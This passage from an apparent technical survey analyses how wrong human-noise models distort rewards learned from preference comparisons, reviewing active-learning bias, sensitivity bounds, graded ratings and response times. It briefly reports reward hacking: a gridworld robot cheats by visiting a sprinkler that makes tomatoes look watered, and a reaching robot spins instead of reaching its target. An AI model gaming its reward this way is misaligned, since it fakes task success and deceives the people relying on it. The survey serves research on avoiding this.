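When β̂ is four times too high, 100 answers reduce the error to about 32% of its starting value, while the stated standard deviation falls to 10% of what it was after the first answer. Reducing the error to 10% of its starting value takes about 10,000 answers, compared with 10 for a learner with the correct β̂. Smaller overestimates mainly affect the stated certainty. When β̂ is one third too high, a stated 95% interval contains the true θ about 83% of the time.

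Underestimating β again does less harm than overestimating it. When β̂ is half the true β, the estimate's true variance is one third higher than it would be with a correct β̂, and the learner reports a variance three times the true one. The learner is less certain than it should be, but its estimate is almost as good.

For every value of r in the table, the estimate eventually reaches the true θ. Adaptive questioning corrects an error that a learner asking about one fixed delay would never correct. This works because β does not affect where the tie is. An annotator picks A half the time when x = θ, whether β is 1 or 4.

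### Errors that move the tie

An offset b towards option A does move the tie. The choice probability becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(β(θ − x) + b)

and the answers split evenly at x = θ + b/β. The learner's questions converge on that point. With b = 0.3 and β = 1, the estimate settles 0.3 seconds too high. Even with a correct β̂, the stated standard deviation falls to 0.2 after 100 answers and 0.02 after 10,000, so the error grows from 1.5 to 15 stated standard deviations.

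This error would occur even without adaptive questioning. With the correct β̂, a learner that asked about any fixed set of delays would also end up 0.3 seconds too high, because θ and b enter the formula only through the sum βθ + b. But the learner can reduce the effect of the offset by comparing options with larger feature differences. If option A keeps the extra metre on ten passes instead of one, the tie lies at 10θ + b/β, and the error per pass falls to 0.03 seconds. Information gain favours pairs with large feature differences, so a constant offset should bias it less than uncertainty sampling, which can settle on nearly identical options. Larger differences would not help against an offset that grows with them, such as a bonus for every extra word.

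The other departures from the logistic model also differ in whether they move the tie:

- Lapses leave it in place and only flatten the curve there, so a lapse rate of 10% has the same effect as r = 0.9 and makes the true variance 1.25 times the stated one.
- A symmetric link such as the probit also leaves it in place, so only its slope there matters.
- Forced answers from undecided annotators leave the tie in place if the guesses split evenly. With β = δ = 1, the slope falls to 0.79 of its assumed value, and the true variance is about 1.7 times the stated one.
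- If undecided annotators always pick the longer text, the tie moves by the full indifference threshold δ.

So an adaptive learner can tolerate lapses that would mislead a learner with fixed questions.

The derivation treats both the real curve and the assumed curve as straight lines, which is a poor approximation for the first few answers, when the steps are large. The proportions in the table are more reliable later, since they apply to any hundredfold increase in the number of answers, such as from 10 to 1,000. If the first estimate is very far from θ, the annotator keeps giving the same answer, and a full Bayesian update then takes larger steps than the formula predicts. The derivation also leaves out the prior, which holds the estimate back for longer when β̂ is low.

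More importantly, the learner in the derivation can set the delay to any value, whereas one that selects from a fixed pool of texts may find no pair close to a true tie. With several features, a pair can also look tied merely because some of the estimated weights are still wrong, and a learner that is overconfident about those weights is unlikely to select more questions about them.

### Active learning bias

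A learned reward usually has to work for options other than those in the questions. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) measure how much adaptive questions worsen predictions for new cases when the model is wrong. They draw these cases from the full range on which the model will be used, and compare the adaptively trained model with the model that fits that range best. Active learning bias is the adaptively trained model's extra prediction loss, as a proportion of the best-fitting model's loss.

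In the first simulations, the learner fitted curves to numerical data. The true relationship was quadratic, the inputs ranged from 0 to 100, and the learner made 100 observations in each of 1,000 experiments. When it fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, choosing inputs by information gain reduced prediction loss faster than choosing them at random, and both methods ended with the same loss. When it fitted a straight line, choosing by information gain ended with a higher loss than choosing at random.

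The bias in this result comes from where the observations are. The most informative observations for fitting a straight line are at the two ends of the range. If the true relationship is a parabola, a line through its ends misses the middle badly, with a mean squared error six times that of the best line. In linear regression with a known noise level, the choice of inputs does not depend on the observed values, and the learner could compute the whole sequence in advance. The bias therefore does not come from a feedback loop between answers and questions. Sloman and colleagues also found that the bias increased with the distance between the true relationship and the best-fitting model.

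Their second set of simulations is closer to reward learning. A simulated person accepts or rejects gambles that offer a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise. The learner assumes that the person values a gamble at

V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and accepts it with probability σ(εV), where ε has the same role as β. It has to estimate α, which describes how quickly the person's sensitivity to larger amounts declines. It chooses 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles.

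When the simulated people followed this formula, adaptive and random questions led to nearly the same final loss, but adaptive questions reached it sooner. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. They distorted the probabilities and gave losses up to twice the weight of gains. With these people, adaptive questions led to systematically higher final loss than random ones. The learner had the correct ε of 1, so the error was in the value formula, not the noise. But extra weight on losses also changes which gambles a person is undecided about, so for the learner it resembles an offset that varies between questions.

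Sloman and colleagues found that assuming more noise reduced the bias. In the straight-line simulations, raising the assumed standard deviation from its true value of 100 to 1,000 eliminated it. For the gambles, they assumed more noise by lowering the assumed ε from 1 to 0.1, and the bias fell. Assuming more noise also reduced the bias, but did not eliminate it, when the learner fitted a linear logistic model to answers from a quadratic one.

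In a control experiment for the straight-line result, the learner assumed the higher noise level but used the inputs selected under the lower one. The bias fell by almost as much as in the original experiment, so better inputs were not the cause. Sloman and colleagues attribute the reduction to the wider spread of the model's predictions.

The finding is weaker evidence for reward learning than it first appears, because the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which divides each squared error by the assumed variance. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation by ten cuts the penalty for the same wrong line by a factor of 100. Once the data outweigh the prior, the assumed noise level hardly changes the line, so the learner's predictions become less overconfident but its estimate may be just as wrong. The gamble simulations use the same kind of loss, so they also don't show whether the estimates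 of α improved. Assuming more noise may therefore help mainly robots that act on their stated certainty.

### Noise that depends on the question

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptive with random questions under several kinds of noise. Its motivating examples include deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one study it cites, participants saw some kidney comparisons repeatedly, and for certain pairs 10–18% of their answers differed from their own most common choice. Answers varied more on the pairs that participants found difficult.

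Keswani and colleagues simulated people with random linear preferences over 3 to 15 features. A learner asked each of them up to 50 questions, chosen by information gain, by uncertainty sampling or at random. In all three cases it fitted the same type of linear classifier to the answers and then predicted the person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. The comparison therefore tests the choice of questions, not the effect of a wrong noise model on the update.

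The response-noise condition added a normal error of constant size to every reward gap, much as the learner's information-gain score assumed. Choosing questions by information gain still worked better than choosing them at random, even at high noise levels. Uncertainty sampling lost its lead as the noise increased, which is consistent with how it tends to choose questions with small reward gaps regardless of how much the answer would reveal.

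In the preference noise condition, the simulated person drew slightly different weights for each question. Both adaptive rules then did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level, probably because random weights make the gap noisier in proportion to the size of the feature differences. Information gain favours pairs with large differences because it scores their answers as especially informative, but under preference noise these pairs also have the noisiest gaps.

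However, the two conditions are not equally noisy. Each feature ranged from 1 to 10, so a preference-noise setting of 2 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 8 to a typical gap, while the same setting of response noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. With ten features, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 7. Some of the lost advantage may reflect answers that were mostly noise.

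Adaptive questions also lost most of their advantage when the learner's reward formula was badly wrong, for example because the person used features the learner could not see. When a person's preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions about options with ten features, both adaptive rules often did no better than choosing questions at random, and sometimes did worse. They chose questions based on earlier answers that no longer reflected what the person wanted.

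### A wrong β̂ in the selection rule alone

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a selection rule that uses wrong values of β. Their method uses D-optimal design to choose both the pair of responses and the annotator to compare them. The annotator with the highest β is not always the most informative. When the two responses differ in reward by 1, an annotator with a β of about 2.4 provides the most information, because the learner can already predict the answer of an annotator with a higher β. A wrong estimate β̂ can therefore make the method choose a less informative annotator.

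The simulation had 20 annotators with true β values between 0 and 2, which varied by topic. To produce the misspecified values, β̂, the experimenters added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each true value. When the maximum was 3, the average β̂ was about 2.5 times the true average. The policy trained on the learned reward remained stable at all three levels, and *Dual Active Learning* concludes that the method is robust to moderate errors in β.

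The experiment tests only how a wrong β̂ affects the selection of questions. The experimenters put the altered values into the Fisher information matrix used to select pairs and annotators, and they describe no change to the likelihood used to interpret the answers. With a correct likelihood, the selection rule cancels out of the posterior, so poor selection can waste questions but does not pull the reward towards a wrong value. The stable results show that the waste was small, but not what would happen if the learner also used the wrong β̂ to interpret the answers, as it would in practice. Every altered β̂ was also too high, so the test does not cover underestimates.

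### When the learner estimates the noise

Noise can make adaptive questions more valuable if the learner models it well. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated users of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The learner estimated β together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. With more noise, every selection method needed more questions, but the relative advantage of adaptive over random questions grew. Park and Collins attribute this to the way information gain discounts the annotator's own randomness.

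At the standard noise level, bringing the error in predicted preferences down to 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by information gain, and 413 with Park and Collins's own rule. Their rule selects the question that should most reduce uncertainty about other pairs near a tie.

Information gain did worse than random selection on test pairs with large reward gaps, and it needed more questions when the reward depended on the largest number of outcomes tested. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, information gain favors questions in regions where the data are sparse and the plausible rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Learning β did not protect the learner from errors in the reward model itself. The error in its predicted preferences rose sharply when the learner could not observe some of the outcomes that users cared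 about.

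## How far the learned reward can move when the human model is wrong

Each calculation so far starts from a known departure, such as a lapse rate of 10% or an offset of 0.3. Designers usually know only that their noise model is roughly right, and they want the learned reward to be roughly right too. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the learned reward, and give a condition under which a roughly right model does produce a roughly right reward. They study demonstrations, in which a person acts and the learner picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

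### An almost correct model and a badly wrong reward

Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed human model. However small a divergence from the model one allows, some possible human stays within it in every state and under every reward, and has exactly the actions in the data as their most likely actions, but has a true reward far from the inferred one. The theorem states that the squared error is more than half the squared diameter of the parameter space, where the diameter is the largest distance between two candidate rewards. That constant is too high in some cases. If the estimate falls in the middle of an interval, no candidate is further away than half the diameter, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the squared diameter, which is still very large.

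In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a high θ favours high numbers. The person picks 1, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model only when θ is at least 0.001. Below that, they also overvalue a small interval around 1, and are a billion times more likely to pick from it as a result. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁴ wide, they still pick from it less than once in 100,000 choices, so their behavior is almost indistinguishable from the model's. Someone who knew about this quirk would infer from the choice of 1 that θ is close to 0.

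The general proof repeats this construction around every action in the dataset. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice, since the human would have to deviate from the assumed model exactly around the actions in the dataset.

The construction does not work for comparison queries, because they have only two possible answers and so no narrow interval in which the human's behavior could depart from the model. If the divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities for a pair is 0.0001 nats, the probabilities differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. Small differences can still matter if the answers only weakly constrain the reward.

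### When the error is bounded

The second theorem requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as a parameter increases cannot regain it later. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example that breaks the condition: moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. If the condition holds, then

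average squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(real behavior ‖ assumed behavior)

where both kinds of behavior are computed under the true reward. Halving the divergence of the human model then halves the limit on the squared error.

The published proof covers finite datasets, but it averages one term as if the data came from the inferred reward instead of the true one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound and needs log-concavity only for the assumed model:

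1. The learner minimises its loss, the average negative log probability that its model gives to the data. At the true reward, this loss exceeds the lowest value that any model could reach by exactly the KL divergence.
2. The loss at the inferred reward cannot be below that lowest value. Moving from the true reward to the inferred one therefore lowers the loss by at most the KL divergence.
3. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c, a reward at distance d from the minimum has a loss at least (c/2)d² higher. Hence (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence.

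Hong and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the divergence for two biases, but these bounds are very loose. For example, if there are five actions, rewards go up to 3, and the person's discount factor is 0.97 while the model assumes 0.98, the bound is 500 nats.

Their experiments are more encouraging, because the reward error grew with the divergence in every case and no small divergence produced a large error. In three gridworlds, a simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping onto a neighbouring tile or gave too little weight to later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated player misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to play.

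For a test with human data, they trained a policy to imitate the pooled play of ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The reward error fell as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. All these experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so they could not reveal errors in which one weight is too high because another is too low.

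### The bound applied to comparisons

A single comparison provides no information about features on which the two options are equal. With two or more features, strong log-concavity therefore fails for individual answers. The three-step argument needs it only for the average loss over all questions, and there c is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of

β̂²p(1 − p)xxᵀ

where x is the difference in features and p the predicted choice probability. This is the Fisher information that D-optimal design uses, averaged per question. (Since p changes with the weights, c is the lowest value between the true and the inferred weights.)

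c depends on which feature directions the learner asked about. Suppose there are two features with weights near 1, β̂ = 1, and the options in each question differ by 0.2 units of one feature. If half the questions concern each feature, the multiplier 2/c is about 400. If only 5% concern the second feature, it rises to about 4,000. If none do, c is zero and there is no bound.

Near ties also make different temperatures hard to tell apart. In the table, the reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and the annotator has β = 1, but the learner assumes β̂ = 4. The learned weight converges to 0.25 in every row, a squared error of 0.56.

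| Reward gap | Real choice rate | Rate assumed at the true weight | KL divergence (nats) | 2/c | Bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 0.00011 | 5,000 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 59.9% | 0.011 | 52 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 0.51 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

The divergence falls by a factor of more than 4,000 from the bottom row to the top, but the error in the weight stays the same, because the questions become less informative at the same rate as the two models become more alike. A designer who checks the noise model only on near ties could find that it fits very well and still get the scale of the reward wrong by a factor of four.

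The error that a given divergence produces also depends on the features. Suppose two features both have a weight of 1 and the learner asks only about exact ties. The true weights multiplied by the feature differences then sum to zero in every question, so the answers carry no information about the overall size of the weights. A wrong β̂ therefore causes no divergence, and the direction in which c is zero only rescales the whole reward, which is harmless.

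An offset of 0.3 on the same ties causes a divergence of 0.011 nats, about as much as the fourfold temperature error in the middle row of the table. If option A has 3 more units of the first feature and 3 fewer of the second, a learner with β̂ = 1 overestimates the first weight relative to the second by 0.1. If the differences are only 0.1 units, the overestimate is 3, enough to reverse many choices. The divergence is the same in both cases, so its size alone is a poor measure of the damage.

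### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between two lists of parameters, a choice that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* criticizes. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 creates a huge distance without changing which behavior is better. The fourfold error in the table above is an example of this kind of rescaling. Two tiny rewards can also be very close but rank all behavior in opposite orders. The paper instead uses a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all behavior identically and 1 when one reward is the reverse of the other.

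In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) judge a learned reward by whether it is equivalent to the true one, rather than by its distance from it. Equivalent means either that both rewards have the same optimal behavior or that both rank all behavior in the same order. They prove that a wrong human model meets this standard if and only if the real person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward, and that reward is always equivalent to the true one.

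Of the departures described in earlier sections, a wrong β̂ passes this test because it only rescales the reward, but a bonus for a familiar format fails because it can change the ranking. The definition of robustness usually does not cover lapses, because it requires that the learner never see behavior that is impossible under its model.

Of the three standard models of sequential behavior, the one that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates the least misspecification. The Boltzmann model tolerates the most, and a third model, in which the person maximizes reward plus randomness over the whole task, falls in between. This supports using some noise model rather than none.

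*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is less reassuring. It finds that none of the three models is robust to arbitrary small changes in the observed behavior. Under the Boltzmann model, for example, reward gaps of +0.01 and −0.01 imply choice rates of 50.25% and 49.75%, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

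Hong and colleagues are optimistic, while Skalse and Abate call the problem highly sensitive. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from their assumptions. The linear bound assumes that the data determine a unique reward and that c is not too small, and Skalse and Abate drop both assumptions. For comparisons, a designer can partly check which results apply by computing c from the questions asked. If c is small in a direction that changes the ranking, the designer has reason to trust the pessimistic results.

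### Knowing the type of error

Designers may be able to identify the kind of mistake people make without knowing its exact size. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much this partial knowledge helps. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and the illusion of control, acting in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. They scored the learner by the negative log probability it gave to the true reward, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

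Treating a systematically biased person as noisy could give a worse score than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but only approximately the right strength did better than one that assumed noise. The same holds for annotators with an offset. If β̂ is correct and the true offset is 0.3, any assumed offset between 0 and 0.6 leaves a smaller error than assuming no offset.

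Errors in the assumed lapse rate can distort the estimated weight more. In the earlier example with 10% lapses and a gap of 4, assuming a 5% lapse rate raises the estimate from 0.66 of the true weight to 0.77. But a learner that assumes 15% cannot predict a choice rate above 92.5%. The observed rate is 93.4%, so the learner keeps raising the weight without limit.

Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can be more informative than perfect rationality. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly merges and stays in lane, so the mistake reveals the preference. Each bias, at some strength, led to better inference than rational behavior did, except one modelled on how people weigh gains and losses. The benefit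 depends on the learner having the right model of the bias, which the simulated learners in that comparison were given.

The learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered, as in the example of the shopper who missed the cheap peanuts. Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the learner's list of options is too small, too large or only partly overlaps with the person's, and by whether the person had access to the best option. The harmful errors are those in which the lists partly overlap and only the learner's contains the best option. Average regret was 2.06 in this class, compared with 0.23 when the person lacked the best option but the learner's list contained everything the person considered. When the lists partly overlapped but both contained the best option, average regret was about zero.

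In the harmful class, the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, a person who wants a short route that avoids lava can choose only between two long routes through it, and picks the slightly better one. The learner assumes that shorter and safer routes were available, so it infers that the person likes long routes and lava. A few such cases account for most of the average regret, since the largest regret among the 24 runs was 24.7.

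Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from the real list of options as from the assumed one, and the two lists are equally likely to have been the other way round. They suggest that designers err towards assuming too many options. Comparison queries mostly avoid errors about which options the person considered, because only two are shown, but such errors can still occur if an annotator reads only one of two long texts.

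### A high test accuracy can hide the error

A learned reward can look accurate on new comparisons and still produce bad behavior. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, including one in which an arm has to reach a target. After 52,326 comparisons labelled according to the true reward, the learned reward for this task ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly. But a robot trained on it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun because fast movement had been slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

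Tien and colleagues then simulated annotators who answered noisily, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both movements were poor, or reversed 10% of their answers. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance fell sharply. On the training movements, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further from it on the movements the trained robots then made.

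The noisy annotator followed the logistic model with β = 1, the same formula the learner used. The drop in performance for this annotator therefore came from label noise and limited data, not from an error in the noise model. The drop also suggests that the few movements a robot will make after training are a better test of a reward than a random sample of pairs.

### Measurements with adaptive questions

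None of the results above covers a learner that chooses its own questions. Hong and colleagues sample from the demonstrator's own behavior, Chan and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues score demonstrations they are given, and Tien and colleagues use comparisons collected in advance. The equivalence results assume unlimited data, as Skalse and Abate (2023) acknowledge in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. In the linear bound, both c and the average divergence depend on the questions. An adaptive learner uses the wrong model to pick its questions, so neither quantity is fixed in advance. Picking questions this way can also cause active learning bias.

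*B-Pref* does include adaptive questions. It trains simulated robots to walk, press a button and sweep an object into a hole, using rewards learned from five kinds of imperfect annotator:

- The stochastic annotator follows the logistic model with β = 1.
- The mistaken annotator knows the better option but reverses 10% of answers.
- The indifferent annotator answers "equal" when the gap is below a threshold.
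- The skipping annotator declines to answer when both clips show poor behavior.
- The myopic annotator gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end.

Both learning algorithms in the benchmark performed fairly well with annotators who gave only correct labels, including the indifferent and skipping ones. On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, the indifferent and skipping annotators led to better results than an annotator who always chose the better option. The stochastic and mistaken annotators, who sometimes chose the worse option, often led to poor performance. Softening the labels, so that a choice counted as 95% instead of 100%, helped only marginally with the mistaken annotator.

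The stochastic annotator again matches the learner's formula, apart from a limit on the size of the learned reward. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity to bad labels, and only the mistaken annotator's results could include a large effect from the wrong noise model. Separating that effect from the effect of the bad labels themselves would require a second learner whose noise model includes the 10% of reversed answers.

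*B-Pref* also compared question-selection rules on the four-legged robot. Uncertainty sampling and a rule that selects pairs on which several reward models disagree did best. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of movements did no better than random selection and took longer. With 2,000 questions, the indifferent annotator answered "equal" more often under the two best rules than under the others, yet those two rules still led to higher returns. Near ties were therefore worth asking about when the annotator could report them honestly and the learner gave each option half a win. This does not show that they would be worth asking about if annotators had to guess.

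The temperature test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* varies the size of a single error. The method starts with a hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. Each round compares movements of the robot trained on the corrected reward with those of a reference robot, so the questions also depend on earlier answers. The test uses only a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and can cheat by visiting a sprinkler that makes them all look watered.

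Raising the annotator's temperature from 1 to 1.1 was harmless, while doubling it was harmful. The second change in temperature is ten times as large as the first, but it causes 46 times as much divergence (0.092 nats against 0.002) for a pair that the learner expects the annotator to label correctly 90% of the time. The result is consistent with Hong and colleagues' prediction that reward error grows smoothly with the divergence. It cannot confirm that the relationship is linear, because the experiment tested only two altered temperatures on one task, and the labels were noisier at the higher temperature.

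## Graded answers, confidence and response time

Choices alone cannot show whether an annotator is careful and faces a small reward gap or is careless and faces a large one. Annotators can also say how much better one option is or how sure they are, and the interface can record how long they took. These signals can help tell the two cases apart, but using any of them requires an assumption about how people produce it, and a wrong assumption introduces new errors.

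### Strength ratings and cut points

Suppose annotators can answer "A clearly better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" or "B clearly better". The ordered logit, a standard model for graded answers, assumes that annotators perceive the gap with some error and say "clearly" when the perceived gap exceeds a cut point κ:

P(A clearly better) = σ(β(Δ − κ))

P(A slightly better) = σ(βΔ) − σ(β(Δ − κ))

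The formulas for B replace Δ with −Δ. Each additional grade adds a cut point, and an "about equal" answer adds the indifference threshold δ.

In an earlier example, a careful annotator (β = 3) answered the questions about one feature and a hurried annotator (β = 0.5) answered those about another, equally important one. This caused a learner with a single β̂ to misjudge the two features. The table shows the same annotators' strength ratings when every gap is 1 and both have a cut point of 1.

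| Answer | Careful annotator (β = 3) | Hurried annotator (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly better | 50% | 50% |
| A slightly better | 45% | 12% |
| B slightly better | 4.5% | 11% |
| B clearly better | 0.2% | 27% |

Both annotators say "A clearly better" half the time, which happens only when the gap equals the cut point. A learner that knows they share a cut point can therefore infer that the two gaps are equal and attribute the hurried annotator's frequent reversals to noise. More generally, let L(A) be the log odds of choosing A with either strength, and L(A clearly) the log odds of "A clearly better" against all other answers. Then

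βΔ = L(A)

βκ = L(A) − L(A clearly)

Dividing the first by the second gives the gap in units of the cut point, whatever β is.

The ratings determine the cut point relative to the noise, βκ, but not β itself. An annotator with β = 3 who faced a gap of 1/6 and said "clearly" whenever the perceived gap exceeded 1/6 would give the same answers as the hurried annotator. If annotators use the scale differently, their ratings no longer show whose answers are noisier. The ratings can still show which questions one person answers more noisily, as long as that person's cut point stays the same. They don't show even this if people say "clearly" when the gap is large relative to their own uncertainty, because βκ is then the same however noisy they are.

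In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language reward models with an ordered logit and learned the cut points together with the reward. They used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, public datasets in which people rate their preference between two responses on a seven-level scale. They prove that if the model can place every training pair in its correct grade, scaling up the reward and the cut points by the same factor always improves the fit, so both grow without limit. This is the old ambiguity between β and the size of the rewards. They prevent the growth by penalizing large cut points, so the fitted noise level depends partly on a setting the designer chose.

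The gains over simpler uses of the ratings were uneven. The version with symmetric cut points had a higher average score than all three comparison heuristics in seven of twelve tests. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the rating to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 49% when the researchers fitted cut points to reward models they had already trained. On a standard benchmark, it made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its errors were smaller on average (0.5 against 3.8). Part of that difference in size may reflect a change of scale, since the penalty on cut points also keeps the rewards small.

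Moving labels by one level hardly affected accuracy, even when it changed every label. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned cut points, which can adjust to a systematic shift. Their other test replaced labels at random. Neither test covers annotators who each use the scale differently.

The noise may also differ between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a model in which each rating stands for a known margin in reward. They prove that one comparison per prompt can never determine that prompt's noise level. Several comparisons can, but only if their margins are inconsistent as reward gaps, for example if the margins for A over B and B over C do not sum to the margin for A over C. In their HelpSteer3 training data, 97% of the 22,756 prompts had only one pair of responses, and just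 12 prompts met this condition. A learner must therefore pool information across prompts and assume something about how their noise levels are related.

### Sliders

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the grades with a slider from −1 (B strongly preferred) to +1 (A strongly preferred). The model makes the slider position proportional to the reward gap until the slider reaches the end of the bar, then adds a normally distributed error. The gap at which the slider reaches the end differs between people, so the learner estimates it together with the reward weights.

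In a simulated driving task with ten features, the learner asked 20 questions chosen by information gain. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.86 when users answered with the slider and 0.77 when they chose between A, B and "about equal". The simulated users made errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

For real users, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation to 0.35, the value that best predicted held-out answers from three pilot participants. If the correct position is 0.2, a person puts the slider on the wrong side about 2% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 28% of the time with 0.35. They acknowledge that the high value may mean their model is inaccurate. People may not move the slider in proportion to the gap, and a larger error term can partly compensate for this, just as a lower β̂ partly compensates for lapses.

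In two user studies with a robot that serves drinks, 18 and 14 participants answered ten slider questions and ten choice questions. Slider answers led to better predictions of participants' later answers than choices did, but participants found choices easier. They did not rate the robot's final movement significantly higher after using the slider than after making choices.

### Confidence

Confidence differs from strength of preference, since an annotator can be certain that one response is only slightly better than another. In the logistic model, strength corresponds to the gap Δ, while confidence corresponds to βΔ, which determines how likely the annotator is to give the same answer again. An annotator who reported both accurately would also reveal β.

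Some developers treat strength ratings as if they measured confidence. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a heuristic that assigns a choice probability to each rating, from 65% for the weakest to 95% for the strongest. With β̂ = 1, these two probabilities imply reward gaps of 0.6 and 2.9. If annotators who give the strongest rating would repeat their choice only 75% of the time, the true gap is 1.1, and the learner overestimates it by a factor of 2.7. Overconfidence that multiplies all the log odds by the same factor only rescales the reward. If overconfidence varies between annotators, the learner exaggerates the reward gaps between the options that the overconfident annotators compared.

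Khorasani and colleagues audited HelpSteer3 to find out what its strength ratings predict. They took pairs with at least three ratings, set one annotator's rating aside, and kept the case if all the other annotators preferred the same response. They then checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too. Their development data yielded 7,165 held-out ratings.

| Average strength among the other annotators (1 to 3) | Held-out ratings | Agreement |
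|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger ratings predict agreement. Agreement was 3.6 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3, and the difference was similar in the larger training set.

The audit does not justify treating the levels as equally spaced. Agreement was already complete in the middle group, so it could not rise even if the strongest ratings reflect much larger gaps. These rates also aren't calibrated confidence levels, because they apply only when the other annotators were unanimous and so overstate agreement on an average pair. Khorasani and colleagues add that the audit cannot distinguish a larger gap from a less noisy judgement.

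The ratings can still improve training. In the same paper, the researchers used them to fit a noise scale that varied between prompts. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% for a version with a constant scale. They caution that the fitted scale may reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it, so it may not match the annotators' noise.

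### Response time and the drift-diffusion model

Recording response time requires no extra work from the annotator. Psychologists often model it together with the choice. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence about the two options accumulates at an average rate equal to the gap Δ, with random fluctuations. The person picks A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. This gives

P(A preferred) = σ(2aΔ)

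average time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. At a gap of zero, the average time is a². The choice formula is the logistic model with β = 2a, so more careful people have a higher boundary and take longer.

Two annotators can both pick A 73% of the time when one has β = 1 and a gap of 1 and the other has β = 2 and a gap of 0.5. The second takes four times as long on average, so choices and times together determine both the gap and β.

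The model does this by assuming that everyone's evidence fluctuates equally. If one person's evidence fluctuates twice as much, the learner infers gaps half their true size for that person. The recorded time must also cover only the decision, not time spent reading or away from the screen.

### Conclusions that need fewer assumptions

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, ask what response times can reveal when the shape of the noise is unknown. Choices alone then reveal no preference. In their example, a person whose attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20. The person takes the certain payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher average utility because on some occasions the person values it far more. A learner that assumes symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the person prefers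 the certain payment.

Their solution assumes only that people answer faster when they perceive a larger gap between the options at that moment. If the number of people who have chosen A never falls below the number who have chosen B, then A's average reward is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the example, the fastest people all choose the gamble, but more people choose the certain payment overall. The test is therefore inconclusive, but it avoids ranking the two options wrongly.

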